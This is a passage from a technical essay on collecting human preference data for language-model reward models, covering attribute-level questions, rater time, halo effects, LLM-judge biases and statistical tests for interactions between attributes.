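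Comparison with the full table overstates the saving, however, because an ordinary reward model doesn't learn a separate number for each outcome. Its neural network generalises from one response to similar ones. A developer could also fit the same 73 numbers without attribute-level questions, using overall preferences between whole responses, much as Go and colleagues fitted their 14 weights. With local comparisons, though, each answer concerns only a few of the numbers, so the rater has less to weigh.

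The longer the list of criteria, the more GAI reduces the number of values to estimate. The rubrics that Reflection used had about 22 criteria per prompt. If each is either met or not met, there are over 4 million combinations, but an additive utility needs only 23 numbers, and one that lets every pair of criteria interact needs 254. Many of these criteria apply to a single prompt, though, so their weights can't be reused for other prompts. At 80 comparisons per weight, learning 22 weights would take 1,760 comparisons of responses to one prompt. Having the rubric's author choose the weights is much less work. Learning them from raters makes more sense for attributes that recur across prompts, such as honesty.

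Separate attribute scores can also save computation. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, used a language model to choose responses that suit a given profile of moral values. Six values at seven levels each allow 117,649 profiles. Their method scores each response once on each value and picks the response closest to the profile, so the same scores work for every profile. A method that writes the profile into the prompt has to run again for each one. Ranking responses by distance is equivalent to using an additive utility, because squared distance is a sum with one term per value. The method therefore assumes that a person's ideal level of one value does not depend on the others.

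### Reading time

When raters see whole responses, reading takes the same time however many questions they answer. If a rater needs $R$ seconds to read the prompt and both responses, and $a$ seconds for each answer, then $k$ answers take $R + ka$ seconds. The next table uses invented values of 180 seconds for reading and 15 seconds per answer.

| Questions per pair | Seconds per pair | Pairs per hour | Answers per hour |
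|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 255 | 14.1 | 70.6 |
| 10 | 330 | 10.9 | 109.1 |

Five questions per pair yield almost four times as many answers per hour as one question, while the number of pairs falls by 24%.

A rater has to read both responses however many attributes they judge. A rater who judges only honesty therefore needs 195 seconds, the same as one who gives a single overall preference. Five raters who each judged one attribute of the same pair would spend 975 seconds in total, compared with 255 for one rater who judged all five.

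Five answers about one pair are also less useful than one answer about each of five pairs, because answers about the same text overlap, as the helpfulness and correctness ratings in HelpSteer2 do. A reward model also has to learn to recognise attributes in many different texts, so losing 24% of the pairs matters.

Some attribute-level questions take a long time to answer. If checking a factual claim takes ten minutes, the honesty question alone takes longer than everything else in the table combined. A careful overall judgement would need the same check, but a rater can skip the check more easily when answering an overall question.

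Local comparisons can reduce reading if they use short descriptions instead of whole responses. If a rater needs 20 seconds to read two descriptions and 15 to choose, they can give about 103 answers per hour, over five times as many as when they answer one question about each pair of full texts. However, these answers help a reward model learn only how to weigh attributes. Edited pairs take less time to read than two separate responses but more than short descriptions, because most of the second version repeats the first. A developer could highlight the changed passage to save the rater time, but somebody still has to write the edit.

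### Measured annotation times

Measurements on long texts confirm that asking raters for extra detail can add little time. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) showed raters a difficult question, a source document and two long answers. Choosing the better answer took 419 seconds on average. When raters also highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list, the task took 455 seconds, or 9% longer.

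Raters could hardly have made about ten highlights and ticked about forty reasons per pair in those 36 extra seconds. More likely, highlighting replaced some of the thinking that raters otherwise did silently. CH-Wang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that choosing between the answers already required careful reading and implicit reasoning about preferences.

An earlier study found that attribute-level feedback took raters about as long as overall preferences, but the two tasks covered different amounts of text. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, had raters mark three kinds of error in one answer to a question and write a corrected version. The errors were irrelevant or repetitive text, false or unverifiable claims, and missing information. In the other task, raters read four answers and gave an overall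 preference for each of the six possible pairs. Both tasks took about six minutes per question. With the same amount of rater time, a developer could therefore collect either detailed feedback on one answer or six comparisons among four.

Wu and colleagues saved raters some effort by telling them not to check facts in passages they had already marked as irrelevant. As a result, the data cannot show whether raters mind a false digression more than a true one.

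Raters can also do only so much in one sitting. In the *BeaverTails* (2023) project, 70 full-time raters at first judged safety and then ranked responses by helpfulness and harmlessness, all in a single stage. After two weeks, the project split the work into two stages, which *BeaverTails* calls a significant factor in a later improvement. A second stage usually means reading the text again, so this kind of split gives up some of the time saving in exchange for better answers.

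### More consistent answers

An attribute question can also provide more information than an overall one if raters answer it more consistently. In a study by Dai and colleagues, raters agreed with each other more often about helpfulness (69%) than about overall preference (62%). They also agreed with the researchers more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately.

Suppose that each pair has one correct answer, which each rater independently gives with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$, so the agreement rates imply that $q$ is 0.81 for helpfulness and 0.74 for overall preference. At 0.74, a majority of three raters is right 83% of the time, so one answer about helpfulness would be almost as reliable as the majority of three answers about overall preference.

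This probably overstates the benefit of attribute-level questions. Two people may disagree overall because they have different priorities, without either being mistaken. Asking only about helpfulness avoids that disagreement but discards the information about priorities that a developer needs to weigh helpfulness against safety. The gain comes from cleaner labels rather than from independence between attributes.

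The reward models that Wu and colleagues trained show a similar pattern. The completeness model correctly predicted which of two answers had less missing information 70.9% of the time. The overall preference model was right 57.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The higher figure for completeness is unsurprising because it is a narrower target.

Wu and colleagues then trained one language model on a weighted sum of the three error-specific rewards and another on the overall reward. In 200 comparisons of general quality, raters preferred the first model's answer 61 times and the second's 49 times, with 90 ties. That gap could easily be chance, though the first model made fewer errors of each kind. It also received rewards for individual sentences and parts of sentences, while the second received one reward per answer. The improvement may therefore come from cleaner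 labels, more frequent rewards or both. The researchers set the weights themselves, so the experiment does not test whether a sum matches raters' preferences.

CH-Wang and colleagues used their highlights to create new training pairs. A language model rewrote each answer in steps, fixing one disliked passage at a time, and training treated each version as better than the one before. People then compared answers from the resulting models:

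| Training data | Pairs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary comparisons of two answers | 277 | 1465 |
| A sample of the stepwise edits | 277 | 1620 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 |

The gap between 1465 and 1634 corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 4 to 247 points. Almost all of the gain remains when the number of pairs is equal, so it comes mainly from the kind of pair, not the number.

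These pairs resemble the edited pairs in a local comparison, but they are less controlled. Fixing one passage can change several attributes, and no rater confirms that the new version is better. CH-Wang and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate versions may be worse if they mix styles or goals. The pairs are also designed to avoid trade-offs. If an edit works, the later version has one fewer flaw and no new ones, so a preference for it doesn't measure how much helpfulness a rater would give up for honesty.

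### Fewer labels for the same accuracy

Zhang and colleagues measured what attribute ratings add to overall preferences by testing the overall score of their jointly trained model on RewardBench:

| Training data | Gemma-2B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 overall comparisons | 64.2 | 68.5 |
| 400,000 overall comparisons | 68.2 | 76.3 |
| 40,000 overall comparisons and 20,000 responses with human attribute ratings | 71.0 | 77.8 |

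For both base models, adding the 20,000 rated responses helped more than adding 360,000 comparisons. But the rated responses, which come from HelpSteer2, required at least 300,000 individual ratings, because at least three raters scored each response on five attributes.

Zhang and colleagues explain the gain statistically. The attribute scores and the overall score depend on the same internal representation, so attribute ratings provide more information about parameters that the overall score uses. Their proof assumes that attribute scores tend to rise with overall preference. It doesn't assume that utility is a sum and would work for attributes that interact, so the gain comes from the extra labels rather than from independence.

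Zhang and colleagues also compare the 20,000 human-rated responses with 240,000 rated by GPT models. Trained only on attribute ratings, Gemma-2B scored 55.8 with the human set and 50.6 with the larger one, which they cite as evidence of the quality of human ratings. Mistral-7B, however, scored 66.0 with the human set and 76.3 with the larger one. A small set of human labels can evidently beat a much larger set of automated ones, but this depends on the base model.

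Another way to get more from each comparison is to record how strong the preference is. The ResponseRank method of Kaufmann and colleagues uses agreement between raters as a sign of strength. Suppose all four raters prefer the same response in one comparison, but only three of four do in another. Training then favours a larger score difference in the first comparison, $s_1$, than in the second, $s_2$. It maximises the probability of ranking the first above the second, and both above a fixed score of zero:

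$$P = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+1}\cdot\frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+1}.$$

This probability is 0.49 if $s_1$ is 2 and $s_2$ is 1, and 0.22 if the values are swapped. The Bradley-Terry model would give both cases the same probability, because it depends only on which response won. With a single comparison, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry.

On the MultiPref data, this method matched an ordinary reward model's score on RewardBench 2 with about 30% fewer pairs. With all the pairs, it scored 3 points higher. Asking raters whether their preference was slight or clear improved the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. The method ignores MultiPref's attribute judgements, so the gain comes from information about preference strength. The method needs fewer pairs but four raters for each. A developer who normally pays one rater per pair might do better by spending the extra money on more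 pairs.

Kaufmann and colleagues also tried response time as a sign of preference strength, because people often decide faster when their preference is strong. It did not help on MultiPref. They suspect that the additional questions about attributes and reasons lengthened the response times and hid any link with strength. If so, asking several questions per pair reduces the usefulness of response time, which takes raters no extra effort to provide.

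The largest reported saving comes from simulated control tasks. In *Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022), users adjust an agent's behavior by watching a clip and asking for more or less of an attribute, such as the softness of a robot's walk. Across four tasks, successful trials took an average of 2.5 to 12 answers, depending on the task and the version of the method. Learning from choices between clips took 85 to 162 answers in three of the tasks and almost always failed in the fourth.

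Most of this saving comes from labels collected in advance, when the system learned two attributes from roughly 200 labelled clips or pairs of clips. In the walking task, users needed at most 5.5 answers on average instead of 85, so the answers saved would exceed the 200 earlier labels by the third user. But one version of the method needs the clips sorted by each attribute. Sorting 200 clips through pairwise comparisons takes at least 1,250 answers per attribute, so that version would need many more users before it saved answers overall.

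The rest comes largely from binary search. Guan and colleagues counted a trial as successful if each attribute was within a tolerance that divided its range into five to ten parts. Finding the right part takes only three or four "more" or "less" answers per attribute. Adjusting attributes one at a time works best if the ideal level of one does not depend on the others, so the method relies on a form of independence. But Guan and colleagues did not compare users whose preferences had this property with users whose preferences did not. The task was also only to find one good option, as in the car-rental simulations.

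### Choosing the next question

Developers can also save effort by choosing each question in the light of earlier answers. In the car-rental simulations, well-chosen questions were far more useful than random ones. Braziunas and Boutilier give each possible local bound question a score,

$$S = w \cdot |C| \cdot \frac{g}{2}.$$

Here $w$ is the utility range between the factor's anchors, and $g$ is the width of the interval in which the local value could still lie. $C$ measures how much that value matters when the system compares its current recommendation with the strongest alternative.

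Suppose factor {h,t} has a range of 4 and one of its local values could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Factor {h,s} has a range of 5, and one of its local values could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. If $C$ is 1 for both values, their scores are 1.2 and 0.5, so the system asks about {h,t}. A value with a $C$ of zero scores zero, however uncertain it is.

Braziunas and Boutilier also suggest adjusting scores for the effort each type of question takes, although their simulations did not do so. A developer who had measured answer times could divide each question's score by its answer time in seconds. A global question with a score of 1.5 that takes 60 seconds would then rank below a local question with a score of 1.2 that takes 35.

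Reward models require a different criterion, because they must score many responses instead of recommending one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an answer provides $p(1-p)$ information about the difference between two responses' scores, where $p$ is the probability that a rater chooses the first response. This is 0.25 when the choice is evenly balanced and 0.0196 when raters choose one response 98% of the time, so the balanced question is about 13 times as informative. But the choice between two almost identical responses is also evenly balanced, and it reveals little about any attribute. It is better to ask about pairs for which several reward models that fit the answers so far predict different choices.

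GAI could help with this choice by showing which combinations of levels remain uncertain. If the subutility for {h,s} is well known except for very helpful but slightly harmful responses, a developer can look for such responses or describe one. A reward model that produces only an overall score doesn't show which combinations are uncertain.

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) presents GATE, a framework in which a language model chooses free-form questions to ask a person about what they want. In early tests, this was sometimes more accurate and took less effort than methods such as active learning, in which an algorithm selects examples for the person to label. GATE does not use factors or reference levels, so the result supports interactive questioning in general but not GAI in particular.

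A search of preprints found no study that had applied GAI-style elicitation to language-model feedback, with fixed conditioning sets and anchors to put the factors on one scale. It found Braziunas and Boutilier's original local method applied only to other kinds of decision. To test the approach directly, researchers could give two groups of raters the same number of hours, one for ordinary comparisons and the other for local and anchor questions, and check which data better predicted overall preferences on new pairs of responses. The second group's hours should include the time spent writing edited pairs, which could easily exceed the time spent judging them.

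## Whether raters can judge one attribute at a time

The savings in the previous section require raters to judge only the attribute they are asked about. A rater who finds a response clumsy may also mark it as inaccurate, even though its facts are correct. This is a halo effect, in which an overall impression of something affects judgements of its specific qualities. Psychologists described it in human ratings as early as 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites it as a reason to judge criteria separately.

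### Halo effects, interactions and correlations

If helpful responses in a dataset have higher honesty ratings than unhelpful ones, the cause could be a halo effect or a correlation between the two attributes. An interaction between the attributes affects how much a rater values honesty, rather than how much honesty the rater sees.

| Pattern | What happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | Raters see less honesty in an unhelpful response, even if its claims are equally true | Change helpfulness, keep honesty fixed, and see whether honesty ratings change |
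| Interaction | Raters see honesty correctly but value it more in a helpful response | Change honesty at each level of helpfulness and compare the effects on overall preference |
| Correlation | Helpful responses really are honest more often | Have experts check the honesty of many responses |

A halo effect can distort the weights a developer estimates even if the resulting model predicts raters' choices perfectly. Suppose a rater's utility is $h + t$, the sum of helpfulness and honesty, but the honesty rating they record is $t' = t + 0.5h$. Then

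$$u = h + t = 0.5h + t',$$

so a developer who fits weights to the recorded ratings will give helpfulness a weight of 0.5 instead of 1. The error does no harm while the same raters supply the honesty ratings. If the developer later replaces those ratings with accurate fact checks and keeps the weights, helpfulness will count half as much as it should.

Pairs of responses edited to differ in only one attribute help raters judge that attribute alone. If two versions differ only in honesty, for example, differences in helpfulness or tone can't affect the comparison. Verbal descriptions are riskier, because a rater who reads that two answers are equally harmless may still imagine that the dishonest one is more dangerous.

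### Confident wording and factual errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of a response affects judgements of its accuracy. They collected 1,500 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from five language models. They used hidden instructions to tell the models to sound assertive or cautious, or to use simple or complex language, and left these instructions out for a baseline set. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another scored overall quality, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. The researchers also carefully checked 300 responses for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

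These are the shares of responses that each group marked as containing factual errors, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers ranked the three sets in the reverse order. They reported errors at 57% of the researchers' rate for cautious responses but only 9% for assertive ones. The researchers' rates are rough because they checked 300 responses across five sets, or only about 60 per set. The true error rates for cautious and assertive responses may therefore be closer than they look, but the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in assertive responses.

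Here one attribute, assertiveness, affected judgements of another. An earlier experiment in the same paper comes closer to a pure halo effect. Crowdworkers sometimes saw a response that a model had written for a different prompt. A correct recipe is irrelevant to a request for a news summary, but it is still correct. The crowdworkers rightly marked these responses down for relevance, but they also reported more factual errors and self-contradictions. They did not rate the responses worse for repetition, refusal or formatting. People seem to separate an attribute from their general impression more easily when they can see it at a glance. Crowdworkers also agreed more about refusal (a coefficient of 0.94) than about factuality (0.64), which fits this explanation.

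Missed errors also affect estimates of what raters care about. In the same experiment, factual errors lowered overall scores much less than refusals did, perhaps only because the crowdworkers missed so many of the errors.

### What correlated attribute scores show

Reward models can have the same difficulty separating attributes. On 1,600 responses from the HH-RLHF dataset, the rank correlation between ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness and correctness is 0.94, and between its scores for safety and honesty it is 0.86. ArmoRM's 19 attribute scores evidently provide fewer than 19 separate pieces of information.

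Correlations this high make it expensive to learn separate weights. In a linear model with two attributes whose correlation is $r$, the number of responses needed for a given precision grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-r^2}$$

compared with uncorrelated attributes. The factor is 3.8 for a correlation of 0.86 and 8.6 for 0.94. The correlations also matter in training, because a developer who increases the weight on safety will also be rewarding most of what raises the honesty score.

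ArmoRM learned from attribute ratings, and the human ratings in HelpSteer2 have the same correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness. Part of that correlation could be a halo effect, but wrong answers are usually also unhelpful, so the correlation doesn't show that the labels are wrong or that raters confuse the attributes.

A better test of a label uses pairs of responses that differ mainly in one attribute. Among HelpSteer2 pairs whose verbosity ratings differ by at least 2 points and whose other ratings differ by at most 1, ArmoRM's verbosity score is higher for the wordier response 95% of the time. In the corresponding pairs for helpfulness, its helpfulness score is higher for the more helpful response 67% of the time, and its safety score is higher for that response 71% of the time. With only about 200 pairs, the 4-point gap could be chance, but a score that measured helpfulness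 specifically should have done much better than the safety score. This test shows, as the correlations alone could not, that the verbosity label deserves more trust than the helpfulness label.

### What people say matters and what they reward

A developer could ask raters how much each attribute matters to them instead of inferring the weights from their choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines how well such answers match people's ratings. It uses PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which people rated the importance of several attributes from 0 to 100 before talking to chatbots. The analysis covers seven attributes: factuality, helpfulness, fluency, safety, creativity, diversity of viewpoints, and fit with the person's values.

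Participants then held about six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. This gave 29,347 scored responses from 1,396 participants and 21 models. After each conversation, participants rated their preferred response on the seven attributes and said how much each attribute had influenced their choice.

If stated priorities are accurate, people who say they care more about an attribute should reward it more. Chen and colleagues modelled the contribution of attribute $k$ to participant $i$'s score as

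$$(\beta_k + \gamma_k S_{ik})\,x_k,$$

where $x_k$ measures the attribute in the response and $S_{ik}$ is the importance the participant gave it, relative to their other answers. A positive $\gamma_k$ means that stated priorities and scores agree. The result depended on how they measured $x_k$:

| Measure of the attribute | Average $\gamma$ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| A text feature chosen to match it, such as similarity to the prompt for helpfulness | 0.00 | 0.09 |
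| A mix of 12 text features, weighted to predict how people perceived the attribute | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Other participants' perceptions of the model that wrote the response | 0.85 | 0.23 |

For example, people who gave creativity a high priority tended to favour models that other people found creative, but not responses with a more varied vocabulary. The difference between the first and last rows is statistically clear, but the middle row could be equal to either.

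General quality could have produced the last result, because models that people perceived as strong on one attribute usually seemed strong to them on all the others, with an average correlation of 0.92. Chen and colleagues therefore removed this common component, and the average $\gamma$ fell to 0.29 but stayed clearly positive. When they instead matched each priority with perceptions of a different attribute, the average was about zero. People's answers therefore contain some information about specific attributes. The zero in the first row may be due more to the text features than to a lack of self-knowledge. For instance, the density of names and numbers in a response was almost unrelated to whether people found it factual.

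The strongest text feature was length, which the survey had not asked about. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for similarity to the prompt. Participants also perceived longer responses as more "factual and informative". This could be a halo effect, but the survey item combines two attributes, and a longer response may really be more informative without being more factual.

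People who asked for shorter answers in their written feedback gave length less weight in other conversations, including later ones. But people's relative priorities over the seven attributes did not predict how much weight they gave length.

Chen and colleagues also tried to predict which of two responses a participant would score higher. A model with the same weights for everybody was right 65.8% of the time. Adding participants' stated priorities did not detectably improve its accuracy, and the largest gain from any personal information was 0.13 percentage points. Replacing the shared model with a more flexible one, still without personal information, added 1.11 points.

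People differed consistently in how they valued several features, above all length, but six conversations were too few to measure one person's weights. Estimates from two halves of a participant's conversations had a correlation of only 0.02. Simulations in which people did differ gave similarly low correlations, so the low figure is not evidence that everyone has the same weights.

Questions about importance have two further problems for a developer who wants weights. First, most people say nearly everything is important. The average answers were 90 for helpfulness, 89 for factuality and 87 for fluency, and 33 participants gave all seven attributes the same number. Second, the questions don't specify a change in level, and a weight has no meaning without one. "How important is factuality?" could refer to a wrong date or to an invented medical study. An anchor comparison avoids both problems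 because the rater chooses between two complete outcomes and has to give something up. For visible properties such as length, developers can ask people what they want.

### Agreeing on attributes but not on the winner

Raters who perceive two responses in the same way may still choose differently. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates perception from prioritization, which correspond closely to reading attributes and weighing them.

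In one of their cases, a user wants to tell a partner company that the user's team would like to write the first draft of a contract. Response A is a long, formal letter about collaboration, and response B is a short note that proposes a call. All seven human raters found A warmer and B more direct, but three preferred A overall and four preferred B.

Different weights would explain this split. If A leads by one point on warmth and B by one point on directness, a rater who gives warmth twice the weight of directness picks A, and one with the opposite weights picks B. But seven raters who were each equally likely to pick A or B would also split 4 to 3, one way or the other, 55% of the time. The raters may also have cared about something nobody asked them to judge, such as length. Repeating the question, or asking about many similar pairs, would show whether each rater's preference was stable.

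Cao and colleagues have that kind of evidence for language models that act as judges. They fitted weights to the overall choices of 19 models to estimate each model's priorities. These weights were stable within each model, with split-half reliabilities of at least 0.91, but differed between models, with an average correlation of only 0.61.

The other human cases resemble the contract example. In 21 cases that had divided the model judges, human raters agreed 92.8% of the time about attributes and 57.6% of the time about the winner. Cao and colleagues picked these cases because the differences between responses were easy to inspect, and asked about only two or three attributes in each. Most of these attributes were easy to see, such as humour, warmth or conciseness, so people would probably agree less about factual accuracy. Model judges that chose different winners agreed on 91.5% of comparisons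 of harmfulness but only 64.2% of those of factual accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

The figures for models also leave out many comparisons. An attribute comparison counts only if both models give a clear answer that stays the same when the responses are swapped. When two models chose different winners, on average only 22% of attribute comparisons qualified. If unclear or unstable answers count as a separate category, the models agree slightly less about attributes than about winners, after correction for chance. They often agree about which response has more of an attribute when both report a clear difference, but not about whether there is one.

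### Model judges that score several attributes at once

Developers increasingly use language models to score attributes, and requesting all the scores in one output is cheaper. But a language model writes its output one token at a time, so each score can influence the next. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) asked GPT-4 to rate news summaries on four attributes in a single output. The correlation between its scores for coherence and for consistency with the source article was 0.98, compared with 0.32 for human experts' scores, so most of GPT-4's correlation can't come from the summaries.

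They also moved coherence to different places in the list, this time with the older GPT-3.5. The model's agreement with experts on coherence was 0.40 when it scored coherence first and 0.37 when last, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Order had a measurable effect, but it was small compared with the model's errors in any position.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (2025) found similar correlations in other judges. For popular judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a chatbot benchmark, most criteria had correlations above 0.93 with each other. The judges' overall verdicts did not always follow from their criterion scores. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a check that predicts a judge's verdict from these scores, with or without interactions between criteria. The scores explained 74% of the variation in verdicts for GPT-4o-mini but only 10% for DeepSeek-R1-32B.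 No choice of weights could recover DeepSeek-R1-32B's verdicts from its scores, so the criteria either missed what determined the verdicts or measured it badly.

Scoring each criterion in a separate request is the obvious remedy, but the benefit for recent models is less clear. Rao and Callison-Burch had three 2026 models score about 5,000 response-criterion pairs, once with the criteria together and once with each in a separate request. Their conclusions about how these models compare with cheaper classifiers were the same either way, but they did not set out to measure halo effects, so some may remain. On graded criteria, the models also agreed with each other more than with human ratings, so agreement between several models is weak evidence that an attribute score is right.

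### Designing the questions

Using separate raters gives the strongest protection against one answer influencing another. Hosking and colleagues collected overall scores both from the crowdworkers who checked for errors and from a group who had never seen the list of errors. The error checkers' overall scores were more closely related than the other group's to almost every type of error on the list. So when one person answers both kinds of question, the attribute questions can change the overall preference that a developer wants to explain. Error checks cost £0.60 per pair of responses, and the second group's overall scores added £0.30.

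With the reading and answering times assumed in the previous section, one rater needs 270 seconds to judge five attributes and give an overall preference. If a second rater gives the overall preference, the total rises to 450 seconds. Using separate raters also means the developer can't compare a person's perceptions with that same person's choice. The developer can still estimate average weights, but can't tell whether someone chose A because they saw it as more honest than others did or because they cared more about honesty.

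Separate passes keep that link, because the same rater returns to the responses for each attribute, but a full pass for each of five attributes takes almost four times as long as judging all five together. A faster compromise is to use separate passes only for attributes that need checking. Judging factuality in one pass and the other four attributes in another takes 435 seconds, plus the time to look up the facts. Trained checkers could do the factuality pass, since crowdworkers missed most factual errors even though they had instructions to use Wikipedia or Google.

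Definitions with examples add little work per response, because a developer writes them once, but they don't remove halo effects. The crowdworkers' instructions defined each error and explained that correct but irrelevant information should still count as factual, yet the crowdworkers marked such information down for factuality anyway. Definitions are more useful for splitting up combined items such as "factual and informative", so that raters know which attribute an answer concerns.

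Randomising the order of questions takes almost no effort and prevents the same attribute from always coming first, though one answer can still influence the next. The effect of order may be small for people. In PRISM, an item's position changed its average importance by at most 1.4 points out of 100. Model judges can also favour a response because of its position. Two small models in the *JudgeProfile* study chose the second response about 80% of the time, whichever it was. Showing the responses in both orders exposes this bias but doubles the number of requests. Cao and colleagues asked about 87 attributes in separate requests and in both orders, which took 174 requests per judge for each pair of responses, or 182.7 million in total.

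Developers can measure any remaining halo effect with test pairs whose correct answer they know. Two versions of a response that make the same claims, one confidently and one hesitantly, should get the same factuality rating. If they don't, the difference shows how much tone affects that rating. If one pair in twenty were a test, the tests would take about 5% of raters' time, plus the time needed to write the altered versions.

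## Testing the independence condition on rater judgements

Raters who judge every attribute accurately may still have preferences that violate GAI. A developer can test for this by checking whether a change in one attribute is worth the same at different levels of another.

### One change at two levels of another attribute

To find out whether helpfulness interacts with honesty, a team could follow these steps:

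1. For each prompt, write four versions of a response, one for every combination of helpful or unhelpful and honest or dishonest. Keep all other attributes the same.
2. Ask raters to choose between the helpful and the unhelpful version when both are honest.
3. Ask the same raters to choose between the helpful and the unhelpful version when both are dishonest. Mix the two kinds of pair in random order.
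4. Convert the share of choices for the helpful version into log-odds, separately for honest and dishonest pairs.
5. Subtract the second figure from the first.

If raters choose the helpful version with probability $p_1$ in honest pairs and $p_0$ in dishonest pairs, the estimated interaction is

$$\hat\gamma = \log\frac{p_1}{1-p_1} - \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

Under additive independence, helpfulness is worth the same in both conditions, so the two log-odds agree apart from chance.

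For the rater with eight known utilities, a harmless, honest response has a utility of 5 if it is helpful and 3 if it is not. The rater therefore chooses the helpful version with probability 0.88, and the log-odds are 2. For harmless, dishonest responses, the corresponding utilities are 1 and 2, so the probability is 0.27 and the log-odds are −1. The interaction is the difference between the two log-odds, 2 − (−1) = 3.

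This rules out an additive utility, but the factors {h,t} and {h,s} allow it. They do require that honesty and harmlessness don't interact once helpfulness is fixed:

| | Value of honesty if harmless | Value of honesty if harmful | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhelpful responses | 3 − 2 = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 0 |
| Helpful responses | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 − (−4) = 4 | 0 |

A team has to check both rows. With the earlier bonus of 4 for responses that are good in every respect, the interaction would still be 0 for unhelpful responses but 4 for helpful ones, so a team that tested only unhelpful responses would miss it.

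With more attributes, Braziunas and Boutilier's result about conditioning sets means that one test can check several at once. If tone, length and formatting are each a separate factor, changing all three together should not affect choices within {h,t}. However, the test could miss effects in opposite directions that cancel out.

### Writing the versions

Editors can rarely change exactly one attribute. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls the ideal edit intractable and instead has a language model rewrite the response with as few other changes as possible. *RewardExplainer* (2026) describes checking such rewrites by having two language models score each one from 1 to 10. One of the two models also writes the rewrites. A high score means the rewrite adds or removes the intended property and preserves the rest. A team could discard rewrites with low scores.

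*RATE* (2024) uses a second rewrite to deal with unintended changes. For example, a language model makes a negative film review positive, then negative again. If the first rewrite changed only the sentiment, the second should restore the original reward scores. A team can also compare the first rewrite with the second, so that both texts share the model's writing style.

Some unintended changes cancel in the subtraction. If the helpful version is always longer and raters value the extra length at 0.5, the log-odds in the example become 2.5 and −0.5, and the interaction is still 3. The extra length cancels only if raters value it equally in both conditions.

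### How many comparisons the test takes

To have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of size $\gamma$ at the usual 5% significance level, each condition needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2}{\gamma^2}\left[\frac{1}{p_1(1-p_1)}+\frac{1}{p_0(1-p_0)}\right]$$

comparisons. If choices are close to even, both fractions in the brackets are about 4, and detecting an interaction of 0.3 takes 7.84 × 8 / 0.09, or about 700 comparisons in each of the two conditions. Lopsided choices require many more:

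| Share choosing the better version | Interaction to detect | Comparisons per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 63 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 700 |
| 73% (honesty in unhelpful responses) | 0.3 | 890 |
| 98% (honesty in helpful responses) | 0.3 | 9,900 |

The last row would take many rater judgements to test. The team could use a smaller change in honesty, such as a minor exaggeration instead of a blatant lie, to bring raters' choices closer to an even split.

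Interactions take more data than simple preferences. Detecting log-odds of 0.3 in a single condition takes about 350 comparisons, a quarter of the 1,400 that the interaction takes in total. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of preferences about infographics, gives the same ratio. It also adjusts for raters who answer repeatedly. If each rater answers $m$ questions and the correlation between one rater's answers is $\rho$, then $N$ answers are worth only about

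$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 answers per rater and a correlation of 0.05, 700 answers are worth about 360, so the team should collect nearly twice as many. This is a cautious figure if every rater answers in both conditions, because part of what makes a person's answers alike then cancels out. Answers about the same prompt are also correlated, so many prompts with a few answers each are better than the reverse.

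A team that is only screening for interactions could accept more false alarms. Raising the significance level from 5% to 20% reduces the comparisons needed per condition from 700 to about 400. The higher level makes sense when a needless interaction term adds a few questions and a missed one distorts the reward. *Power for tests of interaction* examines this trade-off for epidemiological studies with 225 to 3,600 participants.

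A test that finds no significant interaction doesn't show that there is none. With 700 comparisons per condition and an estimate of zero, the 95% interval runs from −0.21 to 0.21, which excludes an interaction of 0.3. With 100 comparisons it runs from −0.55 to 0.55, so a substantial interaction remains possible.

### Testing data that already exist

Teams that have both attribute ratings and overall preferences can use regression. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the levels of attribute $k$ in responses A and B, coded 0 or 1, the model is

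$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = \sum_k \beta_k (a_k-b_k) + \sum_{j<k}\gamma_{jk}\,(a_ja_k-b_jb_k).$$

The team fits the model once without the second sum and once with it, then checks which version better predicts choices on prompts not used in either fit.

The interaction term is the difference of products, $a_ja_k-b_jb_k$. The product of differences, $(a_j-b_j)(a_k-b_k)$, would be wrong because it stays the same when A and B swap places, while the log-odds must change sign. The correct term depends on the level of each attribute as well as the differences between responses. For example, with attributes coded 0 or 1, if A is more helpful than B and the two are equally honest, the term is 1 when both are honest and 0 when both are dishonest. HelpSteer2's ratings include these levels, but MultiPref records only which response is better on each attribute.

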